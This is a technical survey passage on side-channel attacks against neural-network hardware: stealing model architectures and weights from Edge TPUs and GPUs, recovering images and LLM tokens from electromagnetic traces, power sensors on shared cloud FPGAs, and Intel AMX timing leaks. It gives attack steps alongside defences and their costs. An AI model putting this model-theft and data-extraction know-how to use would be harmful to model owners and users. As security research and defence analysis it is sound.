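The attack's 99.91% accuracy is the average share of settings it recovered correctly across the 18 models. For each model, Kurian and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the recovered list of settings into the true one, then divided by the length of the list to get the error rate. The attack got one of MobileNet V2's 308 settings wrong, finding 963 nodes in a layer that has 965, so it scored 99.67% on that model. A near miss like this counts as a full error, and in that respect the average understates how close the copies were.

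Other aspects of the experiment favored the attacker. The researchers assumed that the attacker would correctly guess the inputs to additions and joins, although a wrong guess did not prevent the recovery of later layers. They also considered only powers of two from 8 to 2,048 for the number of filters, so an attacker facing a layer with 100 filters would have to extend the list and spend more time on templates.

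### Recovering inputs and generated text

The same chip also leaks the images it processes. *Leaking at the Edge*, presented by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology at the chip-design conference ISQED 2026, reconstructed images from several model architectures on the Edge TPU. In this profiled attack, the attacker first records the chip's emissions while it processes known data and learns how the traces relate to that data. A generative neural network then turns a new trace into an image. The network can fill in plausible detail from its training images, so the risk to a patient's scan or a face depends on how well the method handles pictures unlike those it learned from.

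In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues extend input recovery to language models, though on an ordinary processor. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public model with about a billion weights, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. They held a probe against the underside of the board and recorded the last step in producing each token, where the model multiplies its internal state, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a matrix to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. This step takes about 22.5 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than a layer on the Edge TPU.

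The researchers collected 120,750 traces while the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". A classifier trained on 70% of the traces identified the correct word in 97.2% of the test traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. It worked only after they converted each trace into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. On the raw signal, classifiers of every size tested stayed below 7% accuracy. Collecting traces is the main work for an attacker, and 250 per word were enough for 89% accuracy.

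A second attack estimated the model's internal state and calculated the token from it, which is possible because the model's weights are public. It picked the correct token from the whole vocabulary 94.3% of the time when the word had appeared in training. For 25 words that had not, an improved version ranked the correct token in its top 100 67% of the time, with a median rank of 54, but never in the top five. An observer would learn the topic more often than the exact word, which may still be harmful if the conversation is medical.

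Alhalawani and colleagues also trained a model to work backwards from the internal state to the user's prompt. In 88.7% of 1,024 tests, the reconstructed prompt contained the exact sensitive word. However, every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one word from the list, which is much easier to recover than a paragraph about somebody's symptoms. The processor also ran at a fixed speed, and a hardware signal marked the right moment in each recording. Alhalawani and colleagues expect an attacker could overcome both limitations. They leave GPUs, which run faster and do more in parallel, to future work.

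### How weights leak

*BarraCUDA* (2023), the natural comparison for extracting weights, targets the GPU in NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attacker as knowing the architecture, choosing the inputs, and recording about 15 million traces over ten days.

The attack uses correlation analysis, a method taken from attacks on encryption. The chip keeps a running sum of inputs times weights in a register, and its emission is stronger when an addition flips more bits. Suppose the register holds 5, or 0101 in binary, and the input is 1. A weight of 1 changes the sum to 6 (0110) and flips two bits. A weight of 2 changes it to 7 (0111) and flips one, and a weight of 3 changes it to 8 (1000) and flips three. The attacker predicts the number of flips for every possible weight over many inputs, then picks the weight whose predictions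 correlate best with the measurements. The attacker has to recover the weights in order, because predicting each running sum requires the weights before it.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of BarraCUDA's researchers, points out two ways in which BarraCUDA's result falls far short of stealing a model. The attack targeted a network with random weights, not a trained one, and the analysis of each weight used the true values of the earlier weights. This kept mistakes from affecting later steps, which they could do in a real theft.

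*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked a newer Jetson whose GPU has Tensor Cores, special units for matrix multiplication. It modelled the combined emissions of the threads that use the same weight at the same time, rather than those of a single thread as BarraCUDA had. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight instead of millions. For one weight, combining several moments of the trace reduced this to about 10,000. Most of the inputs were set to zero so that each result depended on a single weight.

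### Masking, and a substitute for an unmodified chip

Masking is a standard defence against correlation analysis. It splits each secret value into random shares, processes them separately and combines them only at the end. For example, a chip that counts up to 255 and then restarts at 0 can mask a weight of 7 by drawing a random number, say 200, and using 63 as the other share, because 200 + 63 = 263, which wraps round to 7. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies both shares by 3. The first becomes 600, which wraps round to 88, and the second becomes 189. Their sum is 277, which wraps round to 21, the correct product. Each run uses a new random number, so an observer learns nothing about the weight from either share alone. An attack is still possible by combining measurements of both shares, and the remedy is to use more shares.

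Activation functions are harder to mask than multiplication. Many of them set negative numbers to zero, but neither share alone shows whether the full value is negative. *MaskedNet* (2019) therefore introduced purpose-built circuits for the additions, the activation function and the final choice of the highest score. Such circuits make an accelerator slower and larger. *BlackJack* (2023), which proposes a defence with lower overhead, cites masked accelerators with overheads of up to 2.8 times in running time and 5.9 times in chip area.

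An Edge TPU already in use cannot get new circuits, and Google's compiler gives no access to the chip's individual instructions. In *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI*, Dubey and Aysu (2025) propose a defence that changes only the model. They train several versions of each layer's weights, and every run picks one version per layer at random, rather than splitting values into shares. These alternatives are available because training a network from different starting points produces different weights with similar accuracy.

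Layers from separately trained networks do not work well together, so Dubey and Aysu train the versions jointly. For each training example, the program picks a random version of every layer, calculates the error and corrects only the versions it picked. After many rounds, every version of a layer works well with every version of the other layers.

The chip also has no "if" instruction with which to choose a version. Dubey and Aysu built one from ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The program supplies a random r of +1 or −1 and calculates

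ReLU(r) × x + ReLU(−r) × y

which equals x when r is +1 and y when r is −1.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, choosing a version for each layer lowered the accuracy of three small networks by between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The largest network's accuracy fell from 97.68% to 96.30%. The selection also increases running time, because it adds arithmetic to every protected layer, and storage, because the model file has to hold all the versions.

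Adding more versions would not fix two weaknesses in the defence. All versions of a layer have the same shape, so TPUXtract could still recover the architecture. The random number also reaches the chip as an input, so an attacker who controls the inputs, as in TPUXtract, might be able to hold it constant.

### Testing for a leak

Dubey and Aysu tested their defence with Welch's t-test, the usual first check for side-channel leakage. The tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then compares the groups at every point in time:

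t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average signal in a group, s its standard deviation and n the number of traces. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any point, the tester concludes that the signal depends on the data. With many traces and no real difference between the groups, a single point crosses either threshold by chance about once in 150,000 tests.

The result depends heavily on the number of traces. Suppose the averages differ by 0.02 and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. With 10,000 traces per group, t is 0.02 / √(2/10,000), or about 1.4, and the chip passes. With 200,000 per group, t is about 6.3 and the same chip fails. It starts to fail at roughly 101,000 traces per group. A pass therefore means only that the tester found no leak with that number of traces, and an attacker may collect more.

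Dubey and Aysu recorded about 10,000 traces per group from an ordinary network, a network with the selection arithmetic but a constant r, and a network with the full defence. The t-scores exceeded 4.5 in all three. They were highest for the ordinary network, and making r random halved them compared with keeping it constant. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, halving the score means an attacker needs about four times as many traces for the same statistical certainty.

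A mathematical analysis by Dubey and Aysu leads to the same conclusion. Switching between versions makes the signal more variable, which lowers t, especially when the versions differ more. But the difference between the two averages stays about the same, so t still rises as traces accumulate. The defence slows an attack but doesn't prevent it, which could be worthwhile on a chip that can't support proper masking.

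A high t-value shows that two groups of traces differ, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can steal information. Alhalawani and colleagues used the same threshold to confirm that traces for different words were distinguishable, and they still had to build and train their attack afterwards.

### From a small chip to a frontier model

The results so far might suggest that someone with a good probe could copy a large commercial language model, but whether that is plausible depends on what counts as a copy. An exact copy has identical weights, while a functional copy, which would satisfy most thieves, has somewhat different weights but performs about as well.

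Qaiss and colleagues compared the two goals in simulations that gave the attacker perfect measurements without any noise. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the key of AES, the most widely used cipher. For a small image classifier, 150,000 traces did not recover every weight exactly, but 5,000 were enough for a functional copy with the original's accuracy. Deeper networks needed far more:

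| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a functional copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. This is because a classifier discards information as it reduces thousands of pixels to a single label. In the deeper layers, many different images produce similar or identical numbers, but correlation analysis needs varied numbers to tell one candidate weight from another.

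Rounding is the other obstacle. Many models use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are about 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding a product of 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so measuring the sum cannot show which weight the chip used. Rounding also explains why functional copies work, because a difference between weights that is lost to the attacker through rounding often has no effect on the rest of the network.

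Realistic noise makes the attack much less effective. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements and used it to simulate an attack with 12.24 million traces on a trained network. The attack recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second. They conclude that better equipment and more traces are unlikely to be enough to recover a full model, and that attackers would need new methods.

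This is consistent with *Guess My Weight* (2026), which reports exact recovery of a single 32-bit weight in 99% of attempts with only 171 traces. The attacker had profiled the device beforehand and targeted the network's first weight, where the attacker knows the input and no earlier mistake can interfere.

Computing would also be expensive. The unsuccessful attack on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 for 11 million weights. At the same cost per weight, attacking a model with 200 billion weights would cost about $90 million with 200,000 traces, and over $5 billion with the 12.24 million traces that failed at the first layer. The model would also be spread over many chips, and the attacker would have to measure each one. The attacker would need to know the inputs behind every trace while the chips serve other people's requests.

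Some of these obstacles could shrink. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer arithmetic, which may be easier to attack, and both the Edge TPU and the network in *Kraken* use 8-bit integers. A thief may also need only part of a model. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker then has to recover only those. Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering even the first few layers reduces the amount of data needed to train a substitute. Recovering either part would not give an attacker a frontier model that its developer has kept secret, but an attacker can train a functional copy of such a model on its answers without a probe.

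The architecture is a more realistic target. A language model repeats similar blocks many times, and all 16 blocks of Llama 3.2 1B are visible to the naked eye in the recordings by Alhalawani and colleagues. But the Edge TPU processes one input at a time, while Google's data-centre TPUs process many together, so TPUXtract's accuracy is weak evidence of how well an attack on the data-centre chips would work.

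### What physical access means in a data centre

Pankner and colleagues describe hardware attacks of this kind as infeasible in cloud and data-centre environments. That is fair for attacks by ordinary customers, except where a co-tenant can build a power sensor into a shared chip. But a technician, a contractor or the operator can reach the machines, so for them feasibility depends in practice on how long the measurement takes and whether anyone would notice.

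An attacker might need only brief physical access to steal an architecture, because TPUXtract needs very few recordings of the victim and the attacker could in principle make the thousands of templates on an identical chip elsewhere. However, Kurian and colleagues recorded the victim and the templates on the same set-up, and small differences between chips or probe positions could spoil the match. Stealing weights would require leaving a probe in place for days while feeding the model known inputs.

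The probe also has to get close to the silicon, which on a powerful chip usually means removing the cooling. Horvath and colleagues warn that without it even a consumer graphics card may overheat and shut down, revealing the attacker. They therefore tried an antenna on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, and detected leakage from 100 centimetres away through a pane of glass. A t-test on 300,000 of these recordings showed that the signal depended on a single weight in the first layer. The test used one card on its own, whereas in a data centre the antenna would pick up many similar chips at once, and metal cases would weaken the signal from each.

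When developers install a model on hardware that a customer owns, they lose the physical security of a data center. The customer can remove the heat sink, choose the inputs and take measurements for as long as necessary. Kurian and colleagues assumed these conditions for the Edge TPU.

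## Neural-network accelerators on shared cloud FPGAs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a grid of small logic blocks, memories and switchable wires. The customer loads a design file that configures these as a neural-network accelerator or any other digital circuit. An attacker can also use the FPGA's logic to build a measuring instrument inside the chip, whereas measuring the Edge TPU meant holding a probe just above it. Someone who rents part of an FPGA can therefore record another tenant's activity remotely.

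This kind of attack requires two customers to share one FPGA chip, which Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, does not currently allow. The research therefore mostly examines what would happen if providers started allowing it.

### From load to reading

Two circuits on an FPGA can have no wires in common and still draw on the same power supply. The usual sensor, a time-to-digital converter (TDC), detects a neighbour in four steps:

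1. The victim's circuit processes a number. Every transistor that switches draws a little current, and numbers with more 1s in binary generally cause more switching.
2. The current lowers the voltage on the chip by IR + L(di/dt), where I is the current, R and L are the resistance and inductance of the supply wiring, and di/dt is how fast the current changes. A sudden burst of work therefore causes a deeper drop than a steady load of the same size.
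3. The lower voltage slows down nearby logic gates, including the attacker's.
4. The attacker sends a clock signal down a chain of identical gates, and latches record how many it has passed after a fixed time. That count is the reading.

Suppose the signal normally passes a gate every 10 picoseconds and the latches close after 1,280 picoseconds, so the reading is 128. If the neighbour starts a multiplication that slows each gate by 2%, the reading falls to 125.

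Such a sensor is much less sensitive than laboratory equipment. Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues, in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* (2022), needed 400 traces with an oscilloscope and 25,000 with a TDC to recover weights from the same circuit. The weights could only be +1 or −1. They recovered only three weights, knew the inputs, and ran 256 copies of the multiplying unit at once to make the signal visible. A real accelerator also runs many multipliers at once, but on different numbers, which blurs the signal of any one weight.

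### What the earlier attacks recovered

Inputs and architectures were easier targets. In 2021, Moini, Tian and colleagues recovered small input images of handwritten digits from a network with binary weights (*Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*).

The same year, Tian, Moini and colleagues, in *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, went after the architecture. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA) is an open-source design that runs its own small set of instructions, so one circuit can run many different networks. In traces of its matrix-multiplication instruction, the spacing between dips grew in proportion to the number of output channels, the number of peaks gave the number of input channels, and the depth of the dips mostly reflected the batch size. (Channels are the parallel grids of numbers that pass from layer to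 layer.)

The input values hardly changed the traces, so an attacker could average runs on different inputs. Tian and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each group of instructions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 307 groups on the VTA, so recording all of them would take 15,350 runs. The attack distinguished ResNet-18 from another network, MobileNet, and gave approximate layer sizes.

Those measurements came from a laboratory board. For *A Practical Remote Power Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators in Cloud FPGAs* (2023), Tian, Moini and colleagues rented an FPGA from AWS, where the power supply is steadier, and ran both the attacker's and the victim's circuits on it. AWS's power readings refresh only every few seconds, too slowly to follow a computation, but a time-to-digital converter (TDC) on the same chip was fast enough.

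The main advance was in timing the measurement. Many earlier experiments triggered the sensor through a wire from the victim, which no real victim would provide. The new sensor started recording after two large voltage drops, one when data arrived from the host computer and one when the computation began. The resulting traces revealed the dimensions of the matrices. The method cannot detect weak activity, though. One of the three accelerators tested only added lists of numbers, and its activity was indistinguishable from noise.

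A person still had to interpret these traces. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023) automated that step in *MERCURY* for NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. They ran 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers and trained a model to translate a trace into a list of layers, much as speech recognition turns sound into words. Once the model is trained, the attacker needs only one trace of the victim.

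The abstract of *MERCURY* reports an error rate below 1%, but in the results the rate is about 1% only on the training traces. On test traces, the best error rate was 2% when the networks' inputs were handwritten digits and 15% when they were small colour photographs. An error is a layer that the attacker would have to add, remove or change to get the true list of layers. The accelerator also ran at 10 megahertz, a fifteenth of the sensor's speed, and a script started both together.

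### Reconstructing colour photographs

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) extended input recovery to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Each photograph was 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, and had 64 times as many pixels as the digit images in the earlier work. The victim circuit ran only one filter from the first layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. The sensor took up less than 7% of the chip's logic.

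Each recording held 1,048,576 samples, about 21 milliseconds, and covered only half an image, so the victim had to process the same image again for the other half. A colour image took six recordings, one for each colour in each half. The whole process took 33 minutes, nearly all of it spent copying data off the board. A faster connection would remove most of that delay.

An attacker can recover an image in colour if the victim's accelerator processes red, green and blue in turn, because each colour then produces a separate trace. The more common high-speed design processes all three together, so the attacker recovers a greyscale image and has to use software to guess the colours.

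Etim and colleagues measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which in decibels is

20 × log₁₀(1/e)

where e is the typical (root-mean-square) error as a fraction of the full brightness range. Their reconstructions of five photographs averaged 14.4 decibels, which corresponds to an error of about 19%. Simply shrinking the originals to the sensor's resolution and enlarging them again gave 28.3 decibels, or about 4%. On a second measure, structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the reconstructions scored 0.42 and the resized originals 0.78. Most of the lost detail is therefore due to the attack, not the resolution. Software colouring made no measurable improvement, so the colours it added were plausible inventions.

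Even these results depend on the assumption that power follows a pixel's brightness. Physically, power more closely follows the number of 1s in the pixel's binary value, which can change sharply when brightness barely changes. For example, 127 is 01111111 in binary, with seven 1s, while 128 is 10000000, with one. Etim and colleagues also tried to identify the subject of a photograph from the number of 1s in each pixel. Using exact counts calculated in software for 50,000 photographs, five types of classifier named the right category 59% to 74% of the time.

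The tests with real measurements used nine photographs. All the classifiers failed on the three with low contrast. Each of the other six was recognised by at least one classifier, but the best single classifier got only four of the nine right, and an attacker would not know which classifier to trust.

The test conditions also made the attack easier than it would be in a cloud. The victim ran at 25 megahertz, whereas cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 megahertz, and the researchers amplified its power signal. They knew the layout of its circuit, and no third customer added noise. Etim and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, which seems right, because it shows that photographs leak through the shared power supply but not that a customer could steal them from a working service.

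The countermeasure replaces each pixel value with a nearby one that has a different number of 1s in binary. The table shows results for replacements that could differ by up to 30 of the 256 brightness levels. The attacker's figures come from perfect counts of 1s, not sensor readings.

| Type of network | Victim's accuracy, before and after | Attacker's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% → 28.5% | 63.6% → 60.6% |
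| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% → 55.3% | 68.2% → 65.7% |
| MobileNet V3 | 74.1% → 43.4% | 58.6% → 55.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 79.7% → 67.6% | 59.3% → 54.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 84.1% → 73.2% | 74.2% → 72.2% |

The defence hurts its owner far more than the attacker, because it changes brightness by 29 levels on average but the number of 1s by only one. Larger changes reduced the attacker's accuracy further, but retraining on altered images recovered part of the loss. A different rule could change the number of 1s more and the brightness less, though Etim and colleagues haven't tested it. They expect a lasting defence would have to vary at random or with the input.

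### Defences and what they cost

A provider can scan each design for sensors before loading it, but Tian and colleagues warn that attackers can disguise their circuits. Gnad, Meyers and colleagues point out in *Stealthy Logic Misuse for Power Analysis Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (2021) that a sensor can consist entirely of standard FPGA logic. The gate chains in a TDC are the same parts an FPGA uses for addition, so a scanner strict enough to catch every sensor would probably reject legitimate designs too.

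Another approach is to hide the signal in noise. An "active fence" does this with ring oscillators, which are loops of gates that switch continuously and draw power. In *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Yan, Chang and Zhang cite an active fence that multiplied the number of traces needed to steal an encryption key by 167, but doubled the area used on the FPGA and raised power consumption by 50%.

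Their own system, AIAShield, uses noise more selectively. The defender trains a model like Mercury's, calculates which voltage changes would mislead it most, and uses up to 2,048 ring oscillators to produce them while the protected network runs. This adds about 10% to the logic NVDLA needs and also uses extra electricity.

AIAShield can also steer the attacker towards a bad architecture. On small colour photographs, the original networks averaged 60.3% accuracy, while networks built from the stolen architectures reached 42.9%, or 51.8% when random noise was used instead of AIAShield. On handwritten digits, networks built from the stolen architectures still reached 93.8%, against 95.4% for the originals, because almost any network can do that task.

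The noise also misled four other trace-reading models, but Yan, Chang and Zhang report no test against an attacker who retrains on noisy traces. Etim and colleagues exposed the weakness of their own defence with that kind of test. A scanner that bans ring oscillators would reject AIAShield, so the provider would have to make an exception or install the noise generator itself. Masking doesn't replace the noise, because it protects weights but leaves the architecture visible.

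Distance between tenants gives only limited protection. When Yan and colleagues moved Mercury's sensor to five other positions on the chip, the error rate rose from 14% to between 25% and 51%. After they added some traces from those positions to the training data, the rate fell to between 15% and 23%. An empty strip between tenants would use capacity without reliably stopping the attack. Separate power supplies for each region would protect tenants better, but the chip maker would have to build them in.

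Giving each customer a whole FPGA means that no other customer shares the chip. However, a customer whose accelerator fills a fifth of the FPGA has to pay for all of it, and the remaining logic sits idle.

### The objection that nobody shares these chips

AWS assigns only whole FPGAs to its instances, the virtual machines that customers rent. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists three sizes of its current service, with one, two or eight FPGAs. Even the smallest size, announced in AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025), comes with a complete FPGA. The policy dates back to the first generation, whose FPGAs Amazon's Jeff Barr described as "dedicated to the instance" in AIwire's *AWS Embraces FPGAs, ‘Elastic’ GPUs* (2016).

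Published papers disagree about whether cloud users share FPGAs. *MERCURY* states that cloud providers generally let several users share an FPGA board, and the AIAShield paper names AWS's first-generation service as an example. Tian and colleagues, who ran their experiments on that service, say it supports only one tenant per FPGA, and Etim and colleagues say the same of both generations.

The objection holds for AWS today, because a stranger cannot place a sensor next to a customer's accelerator. It is not clear that this will change soon. Researchers were already describing shared FPGAs as a promising proposal in 2021, and Etim and colleagues still describe them that way in 2026. Other providers set their own rules, which a customer with sensitive work should check.

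### Leaks that whole-chip rental doesn't prevent

Two customers with separate FPGAs may still have boards in the same server, since AWS accounts may share physical hardware by default, according to *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Instances*. Etim and colleagues cite work by Schellenberg and colleagues (2018) on power analysis from one chip to another on the same board. An attack between separate boards would be harder because the voltage regulators and capacitors between them would weaken the signal, and none of the neural-network attacks described here was carried out between boards. A customer who wants to rule out such an attack can choose a Dedicated Instance, which keeps other customers off the server.

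Circuits from third parties are a more immediate concern. FPGA developers often combine their own modules with ones from outside suppliers, and a supplier could hide a sensor in a module. Tian and colleagues built nearly this arrangement on AWS, using the standard development tools to link their sensor and the victim's accelerator into a single design with no direct connection between the two. A malicious module would also need a way to send out its readings, perhaps hidden in its normal output. The provider's tenancy rule doesn't prevent this attack because there is only one tenant, so the customer has to inspect or scan the module before using it.

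Providers could also start dividing custom accelerators between customers, as they already do with some GPUs. Tenants would still share a power supply unless the maker split that too. They couldn't build a TDC, because the chip's circuits are fixed, but they might be able to use a power meter that software can read, or a clock that slows when the voltage drops, instead. Before offering shared chips, a provider could test for this leakage by running known networks in one partition and checking whether any reading available in another changes with them.

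## Intel's matrix unit and the timing of its power switching

Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) is a matrix-multiplication unit inside the cores of Intel's Xeon server processors, starting with the fourth generation. It lets an operator run neural networks on the CPU instead of a separate accelerator. Ordinary programs can use it too, so an attacker can observe a neighbour by running a matrix instruction and timing it, without a probe or sensor circuit.

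AMX stores numbers in eight one-kilobyte registers called tiles. One instruction multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third. For 8-bit numbers, this gives AMX eight times the peak speed of the core's vector instructions, according to *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (2026). IBM's Power10 and some Arm chips have similar units.

### Five delays

AMX shares the core's limited power and heat budget, and many programs never use it. The chip therefore cuts the unit's power when it is idle, a technique called power gating. The unit then needs time to wake up, as Apple's Neural Engine does.

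Researchers at North Carolina State University (NC State) tested whether this delay reveals a neighbour's activity. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, timed a single matrix instruction after pauses of different lengths. They found five distinct delays, which Intel had not documented:

| State of the unit | Time for the next matrix instruction | At 2 billion cycles per second |
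|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 cycles | 0.025 microseconds |
| Cold 1 | 600 cycles | 0.3 microseconds |
| Cold 2 | 6,000 cycles | 3 microseconds |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 cycles | 4.5 microseconds |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 cycles | 10 microseconds |

Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* that a single matrix instruction fully wakes the unit, which returns to its coldest state after about 20 milliseconds without use. An attacker's own measurement therefore wakes the unit, so the attacker has to wait before measuring again.

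Other mechanisms could have caused such delays, so the researchers ruled them out. The stages persisted when they fixed the processor's frequency, changed its power limit, switched off its general sleep states or used an instruction that doesn't touch the cache. The processor's power draw also fell in steps as the pauses grew longer, which is consistent with staged power gating. However, the researchers' project page, NC State's *Gatebleed* (2025), notes that later versions of Linux show fewer stages, so an up-to-date server may leak less.

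### How the delay reveals a model's decision

The delay shows only whether something has used AMX recently. It reveals a secret if the model's use of AMX depends on that secret, which can happen in early-exit networks and mixture-of-experts models. An early-exit network stops partway through when the confidence score for its answer is high enough. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, chosen according to the input.

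The attack on such a model works as follows:

1. The attacker submits an input, and the model processes it on the core that the attacker's program also uses.
2. The operating system switches back and forth between the two. During its turns, the attacker's program times one matrix instruction.
3. A delay of about 50 cycles means the model has just used AMX, while a delay of thousands of cycles means it hasn't.
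4. The share of fast measurements indicates how long the model kept using AMX, and therefore which path the input took.

Kalyanapu and colleagues first tried this on a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits that could exit after its second layer. They padded the short path with instructions that do nothing so that both paths took the same time, which normally defeats a timing attack. But AMX sits idle during the padding, and in 20,000 trials the delay revealed the path with 99.72% accuracy.

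### Two unequal experts

The expert-routing test used a small language model with two experts, only one of which ran at a time. Both had the same width, but one had 24 layers and the other had between 10 and 22. The researchers used 784 English sentences for training and 300 for testing. The attack always identified the running expert when the depths differed by at least eight layers, but accuracy fell as the difference shrank further.

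| Difference in depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 7 layers | 98% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 5 layers | 90% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

A coin toss between two experts would be right about half the time, so the attack failed at a difference of two layers.

Experts of different sizes are easy to tell apart because the attacker is measuring how long the model uses AMX. Experts of equal size all use it for the same length of time. Most mixture-of-experts models have equal experts, including Mixtral, the public model on which Kalyanapu and colleagues patterned their test. Mixtral also chooses experts for every token in every layer, so an attacker would have to separate many brief expert runs instead of detecting one long one. The researchers deliberately made their experts unequal, and they cite proposals for such models. The 100% result applies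 to those designs. Identifying equal experts would require a different signal, such as the performance counters that other researchers have used on NVIDIA GPUs.

Some decisions in existing software may be easier to observe. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular machine-learning libraries where a condition determines whether a matrix multiplication runs. The ggml library, for example, uses AMX only when the batch size is not 1, so an observer might learn whether a server is processing inputs one at a time. The researchers built working demonstrations for only some of these cases.

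### Was a record in the training data?

Models tend to have higher confidence on examples from their training data, so an early exit also suggests that the input was in that data. An attacker could use this to check whether a developer trained on a particular medical scan or copyrighted book, which is called membership inference.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the attack on a 24-layer language model that could exit after layer 12. They recognised 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others as training examples, for an overall accuracy of 81%. They could detect the exit itself with 100% accuracy, so more precise timing would not remove the errors. These arose because the model's confidence is only loosely related to whether an example was in its training data.

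The method would work poorly for finding a few training records among many candidates. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, the attacker would flag 78 of those and 1,584 others, so only about one in 21 flagged records would be from the training data.

Published descriptions of the model also conflict. In *GATEBLEED*, a shorter magazine version of the 2025 paper, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) attribute the 81% to the mixture of experts and call it an upper bound. One of their tables describes a model with a billion parameters, but the dimensions in the 2025 paper imply only about 9.4 million weights in the 24 layers. A small model trained on a few hundred sentences can easily memorise them, which makes membership easier to detect than in a large commercial model.

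### Who could share the core

In all these tests, the attacker could submit inputs to the model and run a program on the same core. The program needs no special privileges, and the attacker doesn't need to see the model's answers. Amazon's rule against sharing cores between customers would exclude another customer's program, but not another program in the customer's own virtual machine.

The delays also appear inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment for individual programs. This is more serious than the leak between ordinary programs, because SGX is meant to protect a program from the cloud operator, and the operator can decide which programs share a core. Published work has demonstrated the delays inside SGX, but not a complete attack on a model there.

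Kalyanapu and colleagues also measured a language model's total response time, which a remote client could observe. The response time differed by about 500,000 cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond, between training examples and other inputs. If early exits caused the difference, part of it would probably exist on any chip, because an early exit skips layers.

### Sending bits across a network

AMX can also carry a covert channel between two computers. A program on the server uses AMX to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0. The receiver then makes a request that always uses AMX and times the response, which arrives sooner if the unit is already warm.

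The researchers used an ordinary working network that carried tens of terabytes a day. Response times typically varied by 30,000 cycles, more than the 20,000-cycle signal, so the receiver had to average many measurements. With 500 measurements per bit, it could distinguish a 1 from a 0 with 99% confidence. The channel carried about 0.07 bits per second, or one bit every 15 seconds. Waiting 20 milliseconds for the unit to power down before each of 500 measurements would account for 10 of those seconds.

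An attacker can also use Spectre to extract data from a server through the same signal, without a cooperating program. Spectre makes a processor briefly run instructions that it later discards. If the server's software has a suitable flaw, the discarded instructions wake AMX only when a secret bit is 1, and the next response time reveals that bit. Extracting a 256-bit encryption key would take about 64 minutes. When Kalyanapu and colleagues published their letter in early 2025, nobody had found such a flaw in real software.

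The full paper describes the AMX attack as 70,000 times as fast as NetSpectre, an earlier remote attack, while the letter's figures imply about 350 times. Both use the same speed for AMX, but the full paper gives NetSpectre's speed as 0.000001 bits per second and the letter gives it as 0.0002.

### Thor and the number of zeros

The time AMX takes to multiply numbers also leaks information about them. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, reports timings for 1,000 matrix multiplications with different proportions of zeros. The average was 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with only zeros. The unit seems to skip some of the work when a number is zero.

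The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same server as the model, possibly on another core. The program sends inputs to the model and times the responses. A nonzero input lengthens the response time if it is multiplied by a nonzero weight, but has no effect on the time if the weight is zero.

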